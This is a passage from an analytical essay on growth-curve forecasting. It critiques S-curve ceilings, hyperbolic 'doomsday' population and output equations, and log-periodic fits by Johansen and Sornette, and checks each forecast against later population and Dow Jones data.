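Waiting for the inflection point doesn't settle the matter, because different S-curves have it at different heights. *A Bertalanffy-Richards growth model perturbed by a time-dependent pattern* (2024) gives the formula for a flexible family that includes the logistic. If s is the constant that controls the curve's shape, the inflection comes at this share of the ceiling:

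(s / (1 + s))^s

When s is 1, the curve is logistic and growth stops accelerating at half the ceiling. As s grows, that share falls towards 37 percent, the figure for a Gompertz curve. So if a series stops accelerating at 100, the ceiling is 200 on a logistic curve and about 272 on a Gompertz curve. Wagenvoort compiled 120 histories of technology adoption and found them systematically asymmetric. A curve from this flexible family predicted data outside the fitted period better than the alternatives he tried. These results cast doubt on the usual assumption that a technology is halfway to its ceiling when growth stops accelerating.

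The forecaster must also decide what to plot. Modis fitted both Microsoft's quarterly revenue and its running total since the company began, and got very different forecasts. He favoured the running total and thought that Microsoft's niche might be half full in 2007, which would put quarterly revenue near its peak. Microsoft's revenue has since multiplied several times, even after inflation. Modis had allowed that the company might undergo "a major change", and cloud computing arguably was one, but if a new line of business is enough to excuse the miss, the forecast did not rule out much.

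### Stacked S-curves

One S-curve often follows another as new products replace old ones. Their total can then look exponential even though each curve levels off. Suppose each curve has the same shape as the last but a ceiling ten times as high, and reaches its midpoint 20 years later. As long as new curves keep arriving on schedule, the total grows tenfold every 20 years, following an exponential with small ripples. Extrapolating it assumes that the next curve will arrive, and the data can't show whether it will.

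Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, applied this idea to AI by fitting a stack of three logistic curves to the cumulative number of famous AI systems from 1950 to 2023. The curves had ceilings of about 15, 63 and 1,665 systems, with midpoints in 1957, 1993 and 2024. They forecast that the current wave of growth would fade between 2035 and 2040 unless a fundamental breakthrough started another, and concluded that a technological singularity was unlikely in the foreseeable future.

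The stack fitted the data with an R² of 0.9996, against 0.985 for a single logistic and 0.945 for an exponential. Jin and colleagues took this as strong evidence against exponential growth. But a log-periodic curve fitted almost equally well, with an R² of 0.9995, even though it implies a very different future, breaking down at a critical date instead of levelling off as a logistic would. The two were also nearly tied on a measure that penalises extra constants (168.6 and 168.9, where lower is better).

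The third ceiling is especially doubtful. The data stop in 2023, when the fitted third wave had reached about 42 percent of its ceiling and was about a year and a half from its midpoint. A biased early fit would tend to give similar values. As a check, the study fitted a logistic to the number of AI papers on the preprint server arXiv and got a midpoint in late 2024. But that series also ends in 2023, so the same bias could explain the agreement.

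A better check is to compare the study's fit for all systems with its separate fits for systems from universities, from companies and from collaborations between them. For 2023, the three separate curves add up to nearly the same number of systems as the curve for the total. But their ceilings add up to about 1,260 systems, while the ceilings for the total add up to about 1,740, so splitting the same data into three lowers the eventual number by more than a quarter. Even a correct ceiling would only predict how many famous systems there will be, not how capable they will become.

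### Hubbert's oil forecasts

Oil ought to be one of the best cases for an S-curve. The amount in the ground is finite, which gives the ceiling a physical meaning, and production records go back a long way. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000.

Hubbert's method treats the running total of oil extracted as an S-curve whose ceiling is all the oil that producers will ever recover. Annual production is the slope of that curve, so it rises, peaks at the inflection point and then falls, tracing a bell shape. If the S-curve is logistic, production peaks when half of the recoverable oil has been extracted.

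US production did peak in 1970, and the forecast became famous. Decades later, companies learned to extract oil from shale on a large scale, and US output rose past the 1970 peak. A single logistic can't have two peaks, so the old curve had described the oil that producers could recover with the methods of its time, and shale added another curve to it. A forecaster in 1990, with data from well beyond the inflection point, could have been quite confident about the ceiling by the usual rules, but the data would have supported that confidence only for the kinds of oil already in production.

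Hubbert could be right about the date of the peak and wrong about the total because the date of a logistic's inflection point is not very sensitive to the ceiling. Doubling the ceiling while keeping the early data the same delays the inflection by only about one doubling time. If the running total doubles every ten years, for example, underestimating the recoverable oil by half makes the forecast peak about ten years early. The height of the peak is more sensitive, since it is proportional to the ceiling. A correct peak date is therefore decent evidence about the growth rate but weak evidence about how much oil there is.

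The world forecast failed. Sandberg and colleagues describe a steady stream of later predictions that the global peak was imminent, while production kept increasing. Not all of these predictions came from fitted S-curves, so curve fitting doesn't explain every failure. The forecasters were surely right that oil is finite, but the amount worth extracting depends on prices and technology, and a curve fitted to past production treats that amount as fixed. A missed peak shows either that the assumed ceiling was too low or that production was never following a single logistic curve. It doesn't show whether a higher ceiling would have worked.

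### When a ceiling becomes reliable

It is best to get the ceiling from a source other than the curve. The share of households with a telephone can't exceed 100 percent, and a disease can't infect more people than there are. Such limits are often too high to be very useful, because many products never reach every household. Sandberg and colleagues also recommend learning as much as possible about the process behind the growth. In one simulation, they took five noisy readings from the first half of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 when they knew it. The simulation probably makes the method look more accurate than it is, because they began by treating every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely. The middle of that range is 1, the true ceiling, so even data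 with no information would have given the right answer.

Forecasters can also use evidence from older technologies. Wagenvoort used the regularities in his 120 histories to forecast solar power, and got a median of roughly 80 petawatt-hours a year by 2050, comparable to all the useful energy the world consumes today. His 90 percent range runs from 13 to 470, a factor of 36. He reports that outcomes fell inside ranges produced this way about as often as they should. If so, an S-curve forecast for a technology that is still growing fast should be roughly this uncertain, even with a lot of outside evidence.

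Without such evidence, an S-curve may not improve on simpler methods. In *Beyond S-curves*, Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022) forecast the number of research papers in various technical fields. They compared S-curves with ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extrapolates a series from its own recent values and changes. The two methods' errors were mostly similar, but for a minority of emerging technologies the S-curve's error was about a hundred times larger. They concluded that ARIMA was the better choice.

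People most want forecasts for those emerging technologies. At 5 percent of its ceiling, a quantity can still grow twentyfold, and its curve is indistinguishable from an exponential in noisy data. At half the ceiling, the data begin to give a usable estimate of the ceiling, but the quantity can only double once more. At 90 percent, the ceiling is fairly easy to estimate, but only about 11 percent growth remains.

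## Hyperbolic growth and the date at which it becomes infinite

A forecaster who fits a hyperbola has to estimate a critical date rather than a ceiling, and the forecast depends on that date as heavily as an S-curve forecast depends on its ceiling. A quantity can reach a ceiling, but no population or economy can become infinite, so the equation will stop working at some point, and the fit doesn't show when.

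### Where the critical date comes from

Suppose that a population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, so that a world with twice as many people grows twice as fast in percentage terms. If N is the population and a is a constant, the growth rate is a × N. The number of people added each year is that rate multiplied by N:

dN/dt = a × N^2

The solution is easier to find by following 1/N. When N rises by a small amount, 1/N falls by that amount divided by N^2, so:

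d(1/N)/dt = −(1/N^2) × (a × N^2) = −a

This means that 1/N falls by the same amount every year, in a straight line, and must reach zero. When 1/N is zero, N is infinite. If T is the date when that happens, then 1/N = a × (T − t), or:

N = C / (T − t), where C = 1/a

The growth rate, a × N, is then 1/(T − t), so the number of years left until the critical date is one divided by the current growth rate. A population growing by 2 percent a year has 50 years left. On a true hyperbola, every year's growth rate gives the same critical date, so a forecaster can test the curve by checking whether the date moves.

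More generally, the growth rate may be proportional to N^B, where B is one less than the exponent n in Sandberg's feedback equation. When B is above zero, the time left before N becomes infinite is 1/(B × current growth rate). In the 1960 population equation, B is about 1.01.

### More people, more ideas, more people

Hyperbolic growth depends on contact between people. If the world split into two equal halves that never communicated, each would have half the population, half the growth rate and twice as long until its critical date. With exponential growth, if two towns each grow by 1 percent a year, so does their combined population, whether or not anyone travels between them.

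The usual explanation for hyperbolic growth is that people share ideas. Bacteria with unlimited food double at regular intervals, but humans have the advantage that they can think, as Hart (2026) points out in *News just in*. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, traces one version of the argument to the economist Simon Kuznets, who wrote in 1960 that a larger population contains more geniuses, whose discoveries can benefit everyone. If those discoveries also allow more people to survive, the population grows and produces more discoveries.

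The economist Michael Kremer turned this loop into a model in 1993. In its simplest form it has two assumptions. One is that technology, A, improves at a rate proportional to the number of people who might think of something. The other comes from Thomas Malthus: incomes stay at subsistence level, because whenever technology raises them, the population grows until crowding on a fixed amount of land brings them down again. If b measures how strongly crowding lowers incomes, then:

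growth rate of A = g × N

growth rate of N = (growth rate of A) / b

Together these make the population's growth rate (g/b) × N, which gives a hyperbola with a = g/b.

Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back a million years by checking whether growth between consecutive estimates depended on the population at the start of each interval. According to Roodman, the data up to 1960 gave a B of 1.22, with a standard error of 0.112. That is far from 0, the value for exponential growth, and about two standard errors above 1, the value for a plain hyperbola.

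This is good evidence that growth sped up as the population rose, but something else could have driven both. Kremer's comparison of isolated regions comes closer to testing the cause. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut the Americas and Australia off from the Old World. By 1500 the Old World, which had started with the most land and people, had the densest population and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then Australia. The theory predicts that order, but so do others, such as the theory that Eurasia had more plants and animals suitable for farming, and a handful of regions is too few to tell which is right.

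A different mechanism can produce the same equation. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, derive it by assuming that births depend on the number of possible pairs of people, which is roughly N^2/2. That seems a poor description of how families form, since people don't have more children because the population of another continent has grown. But both mechanisms give the same curve, so a good fit can't show that ideas caused the growth.

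Kremer's estimate stops in 1960, around the time the Malthusian assumption failed for the world as a whole. A commenter on *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's article for general readers, pointed out that above some level of income people stopped responding to economic progress by having more children. New ideas then no longer led to more people.

### The 1960 forecast against the record

The 1960 population forecast came before Kremer's model, and von Foerster and colleagues had only the looser argument that people who communicate can form coalitions against nature. With its three fitted constants written out, their equation was:

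N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

The margins of error were 5.5 years for the critical date, 0.009 for the exponent and 14 billion for the numerator. The table compares the equation's interim predictions for the middle of each year with current United Nations estimates. The growth columns show average growth over the previous ten years.

| Year | Equation, billions | UN estimate, billions | Equation, growth per year | UN estimate, growth per year |
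|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | | |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 9.8% | 1.2% |

The equation's estimates were about 10 percent too low in 1970 and 1980, 4 percent too low in 1990 and 14 percent too high in 2000. They were almost exactly right around 1993, when MacEachern says the equation began to falter, because its curve was then rising past the actual one.

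The failure appears earlier in the growth rates than in the population totals. The equation predicted that the growth rate would rise every decade, but it fell in every decade after the 1960s. By 1990 the equation's growth rate for the previous ten years was a third too high, although its population figure was still close. The critical date also moved later. World population grew by 2.1 percent in 1970, which on a plain hyperbola puts the critical date 48 years away, in 2018. By 2020 growth had fallen to about 1 percent a year, which puts the date at about 2120.

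The forecast did well for thirty years partly because a population total changes slowly. Most people alive in 1990 were born before birth rates had fallen far, and a lower growth rate takes decades to make much difference to the total. The equation's predictions also started too low. In the 1960s death rates had fallen in much of the world while birth rates remained high, so the population grew faster than the equation predicted and stayed above the predicted total until the 1990s.

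The hyperbola's early success also did not show that it was better than simpler curves. On present estimates, the population grew by about 1.9 percent a year in the 1950s. Exponential growth at that rate gives 5.3 billion for 1990 and about 6.45 billion for 2000, and both figures are closer to the actual population than the hyperbola's. The doomsday equation's error of only 4 percent in 1990 was therefore no reason to believe in its critical date.

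### What the margin of error left out

Von Foerster and colleagues defended a margin of a few years by noting that they had to extrapolate only 4 percent beyond their last observation. That is right in calendar time, since they had nearly two thousand years of data and about 69 years to go. But measured in doublings, almost the whole forecast lay outside the data, because by their equation the population had doubled about five times since the time of Christ and had to double infinitely many more times before the critical date.

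The margin may also be too small even if the model's assumptions hold. Roodman is unsure how anyone fitted all three constants together in the age of the slide rule, and thinks the critical date was probably chosen first, somewhat informally. Once the date is fixed, the other two constants are easy to calculate, but their margins of error don't include uncertainty about the date.

*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) describes a test by Johansen and Sornette, whose preferred critical date was 2052. When they fixed the date at 2030, 2040 and 2050, the best-fitting exponents were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. A small change in the exponent largely hides an error in the date, so a forecaster who doesn't know the exponent in advance can't know the date precisely either.

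When people began having fewer children, the link between population and growth changed, so even a perfect calculation of this kind would not have covered what happened. No critical date could have described the result. Moving the date to the 2030s would have delayed the explosion, but growth would still have had to accelerate.

### What von Foerster and his co-authors believed

Time's 1960 report *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* made the forecast conditional on a cooperative world society, an unlimited supply of food, and no nuclear war or other great disaster. MacEachern told Gibbs that he doesn't think the three researchers expected humanity to end on the date they gave. He thinks the paper's mathematics would have lost most readers, but the theatrical date made the paper memorable.

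*Science* revisited the forecast shortly before the date in an article by the economist Javier Birchenall, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark* (2026). Rocha says Birchenall covers the model's novelty, successes and eventual failure but misses the humour. Rocha thinks von Foerster's larger point was that complex systems adapt and regulate themselves, so predictions based on their past behaviour will fail.

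The 1960 paper only partly supports this reading. Its backward extrapolation is clearly playful, since the equation puts a population of one, a "hypothetical Adam", about 200 billion years ago, far earlier than any estimate of the age of the universe. But the paper also concludes "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep feeding people for at least three more generations, because it had done so for more than a hundred. That is a serious prediction from past data, and DeGeurin judges that it turned out right.

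The paper also does not predict that the population would regulate itself. It calls a control on births "extraordinarily difficult" to establish and says that birth rates would have to fall by about half. World fertility did fall by half, from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures cited by Roodman. Von Foerster and his co-authors meant the date as a warning, and the fall in birth rates they proposed largely happened, though not through the control mechanism they imagined.

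### World output and the year 2047

Population no longer rises when people get richer, but economic output might still lead to further growth if people and firms reinvest it in research and machinery. Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a model based on this idea to estimates of gross world product (the world economy's total output) going back to 10,000 BCE.

He began with a theoretical model in which output comes from technology, capital, population and skills, and people reinvest part of it in each. Steady growth almost never happens in this model. The economy either grows explosively or shrinks as its inputs wear out. Standard growth models produce steady growth only because they assume that at least one input grows at its own fixed rate.

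The timing is very sensitive to the starting point. Roodman ran two simulations that differed only in the initial level of technology, capital and skills, which was 0.03107 in one and 0.03117 in the other. The economy with the lower value fell into a permanent poverty trap, while the other stayed nearly flat for a long time and then exploded around 1800.

To fit real data, he used a single equation with random shocks. In simplified form:

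growth rate of output = s × (output)^B + δ + random shock

Here s sets the pace and δ covers gains or losses from outside the loop, such as depreciation. The shocks represent accidents of history, such as an epidemic that might delay an invention by centuries. Because of them, the model gives a range of possible futures instead of one curve, which is a real improvement on the 1960 method. The estimate of B was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and the median date for output to become infinite was 2047.

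The random shocks hardly reduce the certainty of an explosion in the fitted model, which gives a probability of about 10^−69 that output never explodes. Nobody should apply that probability to the real world, and Roodman does not. He says that the projection conflicts with the laws of physics. Like the 5.5-year margin, the probability assumes that the equation holds for ever. The shocks account for bad luck within the model but not for the possibility that the model is wrong.

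Recent data also fit the 2047 date poorly. Without shocks or depreciation, a curve with a B of 0.55 that becomes infinite in 2047 would have multiplied output by about 2.6 between 2000 and 2019. By Roodman's figures, output only doubled. A curve with the same B that doubled in that time would become infinite around 2060. The economy was already growing more slowly than the fitted trend, just as population was by the 1980s.

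Roodman acknowledges that output per person in the United States has grown by a steady 1.7 percent or so a year since 1820, with no sign of an explosion. He replies that economists have no equally simple theory of why growth has been so steady, so the past two centuries could be a temporary departure from a much longer acceleration. A colleague disagreed in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, arguing that if each new idea is harder to find than the last, exponential growth in output needs exponential growth in population. Output can accelerate when more output leads to more people, but there is no reason to expect acceleration once that link has gone. On this view, the same theory explains both the ancient acceleration and why growth has not risen since 1880.

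Roodman's main conclusion is weaker than the fitted date of 2047 suggests. He argues that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth make it look, which seems reasonable. He thinks output could rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if growth destroys something it depends on. In a version of his model where growth can use up natural resources, output no longer becomes infinite, and explosive growth can turn into collapse.

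### How far back the hyperbola goes

Roodman's case for a long acceleration depends on data from before 1800, and those data are poor. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who commented on earlier versions of Roodman's paper, argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that estimates for ancient times are too unreliable to show that growth was hyperbolic.

Simple arithmetic supports him. Early populations grew by about 0.036 percent a year, or 43 percent in a thousand years. If the population estimates at the start and end of a millennium could each be wrong by a factor of 1.5, the measured change could be anything from a fall of a third to a tripling. Nobody could tell from such figures whether the growth rate was constant or slowly rising.

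Compilers may also make ancient history look smoother than it was by filling gaps with plausible trends. Roodman reports that most of his observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of his model's predictions for them. He presents this as a good fit, but only about a fifth would fall there if the model had the right amount of randomness. The series is smoother than the model implies, perhaps because parts of it are interpolated.

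Poor data can still show that growth accelerated. At 1 percent a year, a population doubles every 70 years, so growth cannot have stayed near modern rates for most of the past ten thousand years. It is unclear whether growth rose continuously along one hyperbola or jumped a few times, with farming and then with industry. The economist Robin Hanson fitted the second pattern in 2000, treating world output as a sum of exponentials with different growth rates, each of which dominated in turn.

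Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, found a break of this kind in population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Until about 1700, his best fit was a curve that starts exponential and gradually becomes hyperbolic, with a critical date of 3130. Around 1693 the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. From then on, the data followed a much steeper hyperbola with a critical date of 2030. If growth had stayed on the earlier curve, there would be about 0.8 billion people today.

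This undermines a calculation in the 1960 paper. Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, but they assumed that one hyperbola covered the whole period. On Yakovenko's figures, somebody who fitted the data up to 1700 would have put the critical date eleven centuries later than they did. The same assumption explains why Elizabeth's 110-year margin would not have covered an acceleration and why the 5.5-year margin did not cover a slowdown.

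Yakovenko says the steeper hyperbola lasted until 2000, but it seems to have ended earlier. With his constants, it gives 8.5 billion people for 2000, over a third too many. He looks for hyperbolas by plotting 1/N, where N is the population. This turns a hyperbola into a straight line, but it also squeezes large populations together near zero, so a miss of more than two billion people looks small.

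He replaces the infinity with a peak:

N = C / √((T − t)^2 + τ^2)

Far from T, this is almost the same as the hyperbola. Near T, the constant τ, which he estimates at 32 years, keeps the denominator above zero, so the population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then declines. Yakovenko chose this form because physicists use it for curves that approach each other without crossing. The formula contains nothing about births or deaths, and it makes the decline a mirror image of the rise.

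This forecast already looks doubtful. The United Nations figures that DeGeurin cites put the world population at about 8.3 billion in October 2026. Yakovenko used World Bank totals, which run slightly lower, so the population level alone doesn't show whether his forecast is wrong. But his curve implies growth of only about 0.3 percent a year by late 2026, while the United Nations puts it at nearly 0.9 percent and expects the population to peak in the 2080s. As evidence for an earlier peak, IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports an analysis that fertility is probably already too low to keep the population constant in the long run. Growth can still continue for decades after fertility falls that low, because the large generations born earlier are still having children.

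### What a critical date can mean

Bellina and colleagues argue that estimating a reliable critical date is "almost impossible" because the statistical errors are so large. They support this partly with the example of Charlemagne and Napoleon, but they misread the 1960 paper's margins of error, 300 and 30 years, as predictions of the time left until doomsday. Their conclusion doesn't depend on this example. The exponents that Johansen and Sornette found for three different dates support it, as does the break around 1700.

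They also argue that the infinity comes from treating time as continuous. In a model that moves forward in steps, the population is finite after any number of steps, so there is no critical date. This is correct, but it makes little practical difference. The hyperbola 100/(100 − t), for example, starts at 1 and becomes infinite in year 100. If it grows once a year instead of continuously, it is only about 30 in year 100, but it reaches about 400 in year 105 and more than 10^22 in year 110, so the steps postpone the absurd values by a decade.

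Bellina and colleagues also point out that these models leave out whatever will eventually limit growth, and they conclude that the critical date has practically nothing to do with when growth slows. This is a slight overstatement, because the equation must fail by that date at the latest, even though the date doesn't show when a limit will take effect.

A known limit on the growth rate can bring that deadline forward. The Hutterites, a North American religious community known for very large families, grew by about 4 percent a year between 1880 and 1950, close to the fastest any human population has grown through births alone. The 1960 equation reaches 4 percent a year in 2002, about 25 years before its critical date. Someone who accepted all its constants could therefore have worked out in 1960 that it would fail by 2002. Growth began to slow about thirty years before that.

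World output has no biological limit of this kind, so Roodman's curve could hold until much closer to its critical date. With a B of 0.55, output would be growing by 30 percent a year about six years before that date, and by 100 percent a year less than two years before it. The trend has to break before the critical date, but the equation can't be used to predict whether it will end in a slowdown, a collapse or a period of very fast growth that levels off.

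## Log-periodic fits

Fitting a plain hyperbola gives a poor estimate of the critical date, because a small change in the exponent can hide an error of decades. Supporters of log-periodic fits hope to improve the estimate using the swings around the trend. If the swings shorten in a regular way, their past spacing shows how much time is left. Sornette and Johansen argue in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes* that the oscillations improve the estimate of the critical date because the fit can "lock-in" on them.

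### Where the oscillations come from

The oscillations appear when the exponent of a power law becomes a complex number, meaning one that includes i, the square root of −1. Replacing z with z + iω gives:

(T − t)^(z + iω) = (T − t)^z × e^(iω × ln(T − t))

The last factor always has size 1, and its real part is a cosine. So the real part of the whole expression is:

(T − t)^z × cos(ω × ln(T − t))

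The cosine completes a cycle whenever ω × ln(T − t) changes by 2π. This happens each time the remaining time shrinks by the factor:

λ = e^(2π/ω)

If ω is 6.3, λ is about 2.7, and peaks might come 270, 100, 37 and 14 years before the critical date.

On a plain power law, dividing the remaining time by any number multiplies the quantity by a factor that depends only on that number. Physicists call this scale invariance. With a complex exponent, it holds only for λ and its powers. This weaker property is called discrete scale invariance, which can arise in systems that change in steps of a constant ratio. For example, if the fibres in a material form bundles, and those bundles form larger bundles, damage may spread quickly through one level and then pause before the next level gives way.

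Didier Sornette began looking for log-periodic patterns in 1991, while working on the pressure tanks of the European Ariane rockets. According to Sornette and Johansen, engineers now routinely use a patented version of the method to check these tanks. Engineers can burst many tanks to see whether the method works, but forecasters have only one world population to test it on.

Sornette and Johansen also warn that log-periodic oscillations aren't enough to show that a system is near a critical point, since many systems far from one have them too. A forecaster therefore needs a mechanism that links the oscillations to the critical date. For world population, Johansen and Sornette offer a model in which people, capital and technology feed one another's growth. The model produces an infinity but no oscillations, and they justify the oscillations only by general arguments about complex systems.

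### The population forecast for 2052

Johansen and Sornette fitted curves to estimates of world population for 18 dates from year 0 to 1998, only three of them before 1500. A power law without oscillations gave a critical date of 2078. Adding oscillations reduced the typical error from 111 million people to 30 million and gave two solutions, with critical dates of 2056 and 2079. They preferred the 2056 solution because it fitted better.

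Seven constants are a lot for 18 data points. Johansen and Sornette reply that only the critical date, z and ω really matter. Once the other constants are set, A, B and D follow from linear equations, and θ only sets the unit of time. But the data still determine all seven values, so all seven help the curve fit.

The typical miss fell by more than three extra constants would usually achieve if the misses were random, but they probably weren't. Johansen and Sornette note that population figures for past centuries come from statistical models, which tend to produce smooth series. A power law will then run above several neighbouring points and below the next few, and almost any curve with a few more bends will fit much better. The fitted oscillation stays within about 8 percent of the trend, which is less than the likely error in the older estimates. It also completes more than one full cycle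 before 1500, a period with only three data points.

The range of 2052 plus or minus 10 came from fitting the equation to eight versions of the data. Leaving out the oldest one, two or three points made little difference, giving 2053, 2059 and 2058. The most recent points affected the result much more.

| Last data point | Critical date | Years still to go |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
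| 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| October 1999 | 2062 | 62 |

Adding thirty years of new data moved the critical date 28 years later, so it was still about 60 years away. If population had followed a true hyperbola, the date would not have moved. The shift is another sign that population growth had stopped accelerating.

Johansen and Sornette treated the fit ending in 1970 as an exception. The other seven dates run from 2043 to 2062. The published range just covers these, but it excludes 2079, the second solution for the full data, and 2078, the date from the plain power law. Because each of the eight versions contains at least 15 of the same 19 points, the fitted dates would tend to agree even if the equation were wrong. The ten-year margin shows how much the preferred solution moves when a few points are added or removed, not how far the forecast is likely to miss.

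### The Dow Jones fit and other support

Johansen and Sornette were impressed that economic data pointed to the same date as population. For world output, however, they tried critical dates of 2040, 2050 and 2060 instead of estimating one, and found that the power law described the data quite satisfactorily with each. Output is therefore compatible with a critical date around 2052, but also with 2040 or 2060.

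They did estimate a date for the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies. Their series had about 2,500 monthly values from 1790 to 1999, but the index only goes back to 1896, and the earlier values are a reconstruction. A power law without oscillations gave 2068. The seven-constant equation did not fit the financial indices significantly better, so they used a version with nine constants, which lets the rhythm of the oscillations change over time.

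An equation this flexible can fit the same data in many ways. To choose between the fits, Johansen and Sornette set limits on three of the constants, based partly on earlier work on stock market crashes, and discarded most of the fits for falling outside them. Five fits remained, with critical dates of 2053, 2046, 2067, 2009 and 2007. The typical errors of the first two differed by less than a hundredth of one percent, and the third fit's error was only 0.3 percent larger, so the data were not enough to choose between 2046, 2053 and 2067.

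Limits like these are reasonable if a theory supplies them, but they make the result look more precise than the data alone would. They also make the agreement between the two forecasts weaker evidence. Johansen and Sornette point out that ω was 6.5 for the Dow and 6.3 for population. But they had accepted only values between 4.5 and 9 for the Dow and had more confidence in those near the middle, so a value close to 6.5 was likely from the start.

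In a note added before publication, they cite further support from the astrophysicist Laurent Nottale, the palaeontologist Jean Chaline and the economist Pierre Grou. The three had applied log-periodic dating to the history of civilisation and, in their 2000 book *Les arbres de l'évolution*, to the branching of evolutionary trees. For civilisation they used 14 dates of economic crisis, from the Neolithic in 6500 BCE to the United States in 1975. They found that the time left until a critical date of 2080, plus or minus 30 years, shrank by a factor of 1.32 from one crisis to the next.

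This is a milestone series, so the doubts about who chose the events, and when, apply here too. The fit also seems to need about three crises that are not on the list, because going from 6500 BCE to 1975 in steps of 1.32 takes about 16 steps and 14 dates give only 13. If an analyst can assume missing events wherever the spacing is too wide, a constant ratio becomes much easier to find.

### The forecasts against the record

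Both fits imply values for dates that have already passed. The population result depends slightly on how one rounds the published constants. With an exponent of −1.4, the preferred fit gives 13.3 billion people for 2025, and with −1.39 it gives 13.8 billion. The rounded constants also give too few people for 1998, and rescaling the curve to match that year raises the 2025 figure to about 15 billion. Johansen and Sornette published the Dow figures themselves.

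| Quantity | Date | Value from the fit | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 2010 | 8 to 9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| World population | 2025 | 13 to 15 billion | 8.2 billion |
| Dow Jones index | 2018–2020 | 36,000 to 40,000 | 30,606 at its highest close |
| Dow Jones index | 2026 | 100,000 | 50,761 on 4 December |

The population fit was at least 14 percent too high after about ten years and at least 60 percent too high after 25. A much simpler method, extending the 1990s growth rate of about 1.5 percent a year from 2000, would have been more accurate. It gives a world population of 9.0 billion for 2025, about 10 percent too high.

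The first Dow forecast was fairly accurate. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021, less than a year late. But the distinctive prediction was that growth would keep accelerating. The Dow had to rise by about 15 percent a year to get from about 38,000 in 2019 to 100,000 in 2026. It rose by about 9 percent a year from the end of 2020, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) gives a close of 50,760.79 with less than four weeks of 2026 left. Here too, constant growth was a better guide. Extending the Dow's twentieth-century growth rate of 5.3 percent a year from the end of 1999 gives about 46,000 for December 2026.

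Johansen and Sornette advised taking the Dow extrapolation with a "hand-full of salt", because the equation becomes unreliable close to the critical date. They also noted that their figures were not far from those in several popular books of the time, one of which predicted a Dow of 100,000 in 2020. They found the similarity interesting, but it may only show that they and the books were extrapolating from the same bull market. Their data ended in late 1999, shortly before the technology bubble burst, and the Dow did not rise above its January 2000 peak and stay there until several years later.

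### What the forecast still excludes

Johansen and Sornette counted the slowdown in population growth as the start of the transition because, they argued, friction and finite size round off the curve in any real system as the critical date approaches. Their example is a coin spinning on a table. In the ideal equations, the coin wobbles faster and faster and comes to rest after infinitely many turns in a finite time. A real coin also wobbles faster and faster until it stops, but air drag and contact with the table stop it slightly earlier.

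The ideal equations describe the coin until very near the end. Population growth departed from them about 80 years before the critical date, which Johansen and Sornette play down as only 4 percent of the two thousand years they studied. But they published the forecast about 50 years before that date. If growth can depart from the equations 80 years early, that allowance covers the whole forecast period, so no population figure between 2001 and 2052 could count against the forecast.

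The reply is also hard to reconcile with how they made the fit. If growth had left the ideal curve by 1970, they should not have used later figures to fit that curve. Using only the data up to 1970 avoids this problem, and it gave 2034, the date they set aside.

Hüsler and Sornette (2011) revisited the population data in *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth*. They found that population growth had accelerated until about 1960, then slowed and settled at roughly 1 percent a year. From 1970 to 2008, a power law and an exponential fitted equally well, and they preferred the exponential because it is simpler. They calculated that if growth stayed at 1 percent, the population would pass 13 billion by 2079, whereas the 2001 fit reaches that figure by 2025.

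Hüsler and Sornette still interpret singularities as signs of a change of regime, and say that demographers who criticised the 1960 doomsday paper missed this point. Their defence has some merit, because growth did change. But if the change was the slowdown of the 1960s, a critical date of 2052 is more than 80 years too late. If the change is still to come, the population should have stayed much closer to the curve.

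The 2001 paper is unclear about what the new regime would be. The possibilities it lists include a severe recession, rich communities living behind fortifications, a smooth shift to an ecologically sustainable economy, and a new era of accelerating growth in space. Almost the only outcome that would contradict the forecast is a population that keeps growing exponentially far beyond 2062 with no other great change.

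### Testing the method on financial crashes

Markets crash often enough for researchers to test log-periodic forecasts without waiting half a century. In theory, traders imitate one another, which makes a bubble increasingly likely to burst. Investors will stay in only if prices rise fast enough to make up for the growing risk. The price therefore accelerates, and if the networks of imitating traders have a certain structure, it also oscillates log-periodically. A crash is most likely at the critical date, but it may come earlier, or the bubble may fade without a crash.

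Johansen, Sornette and Ledoit wrote in *Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance* (1999) that they knew of no major crash in the previous two decades that followed a long bubble but lacked the log-periodic pattern. Even if they are right, a forecaster also needs to know how often the pattern appears when no crash follows.

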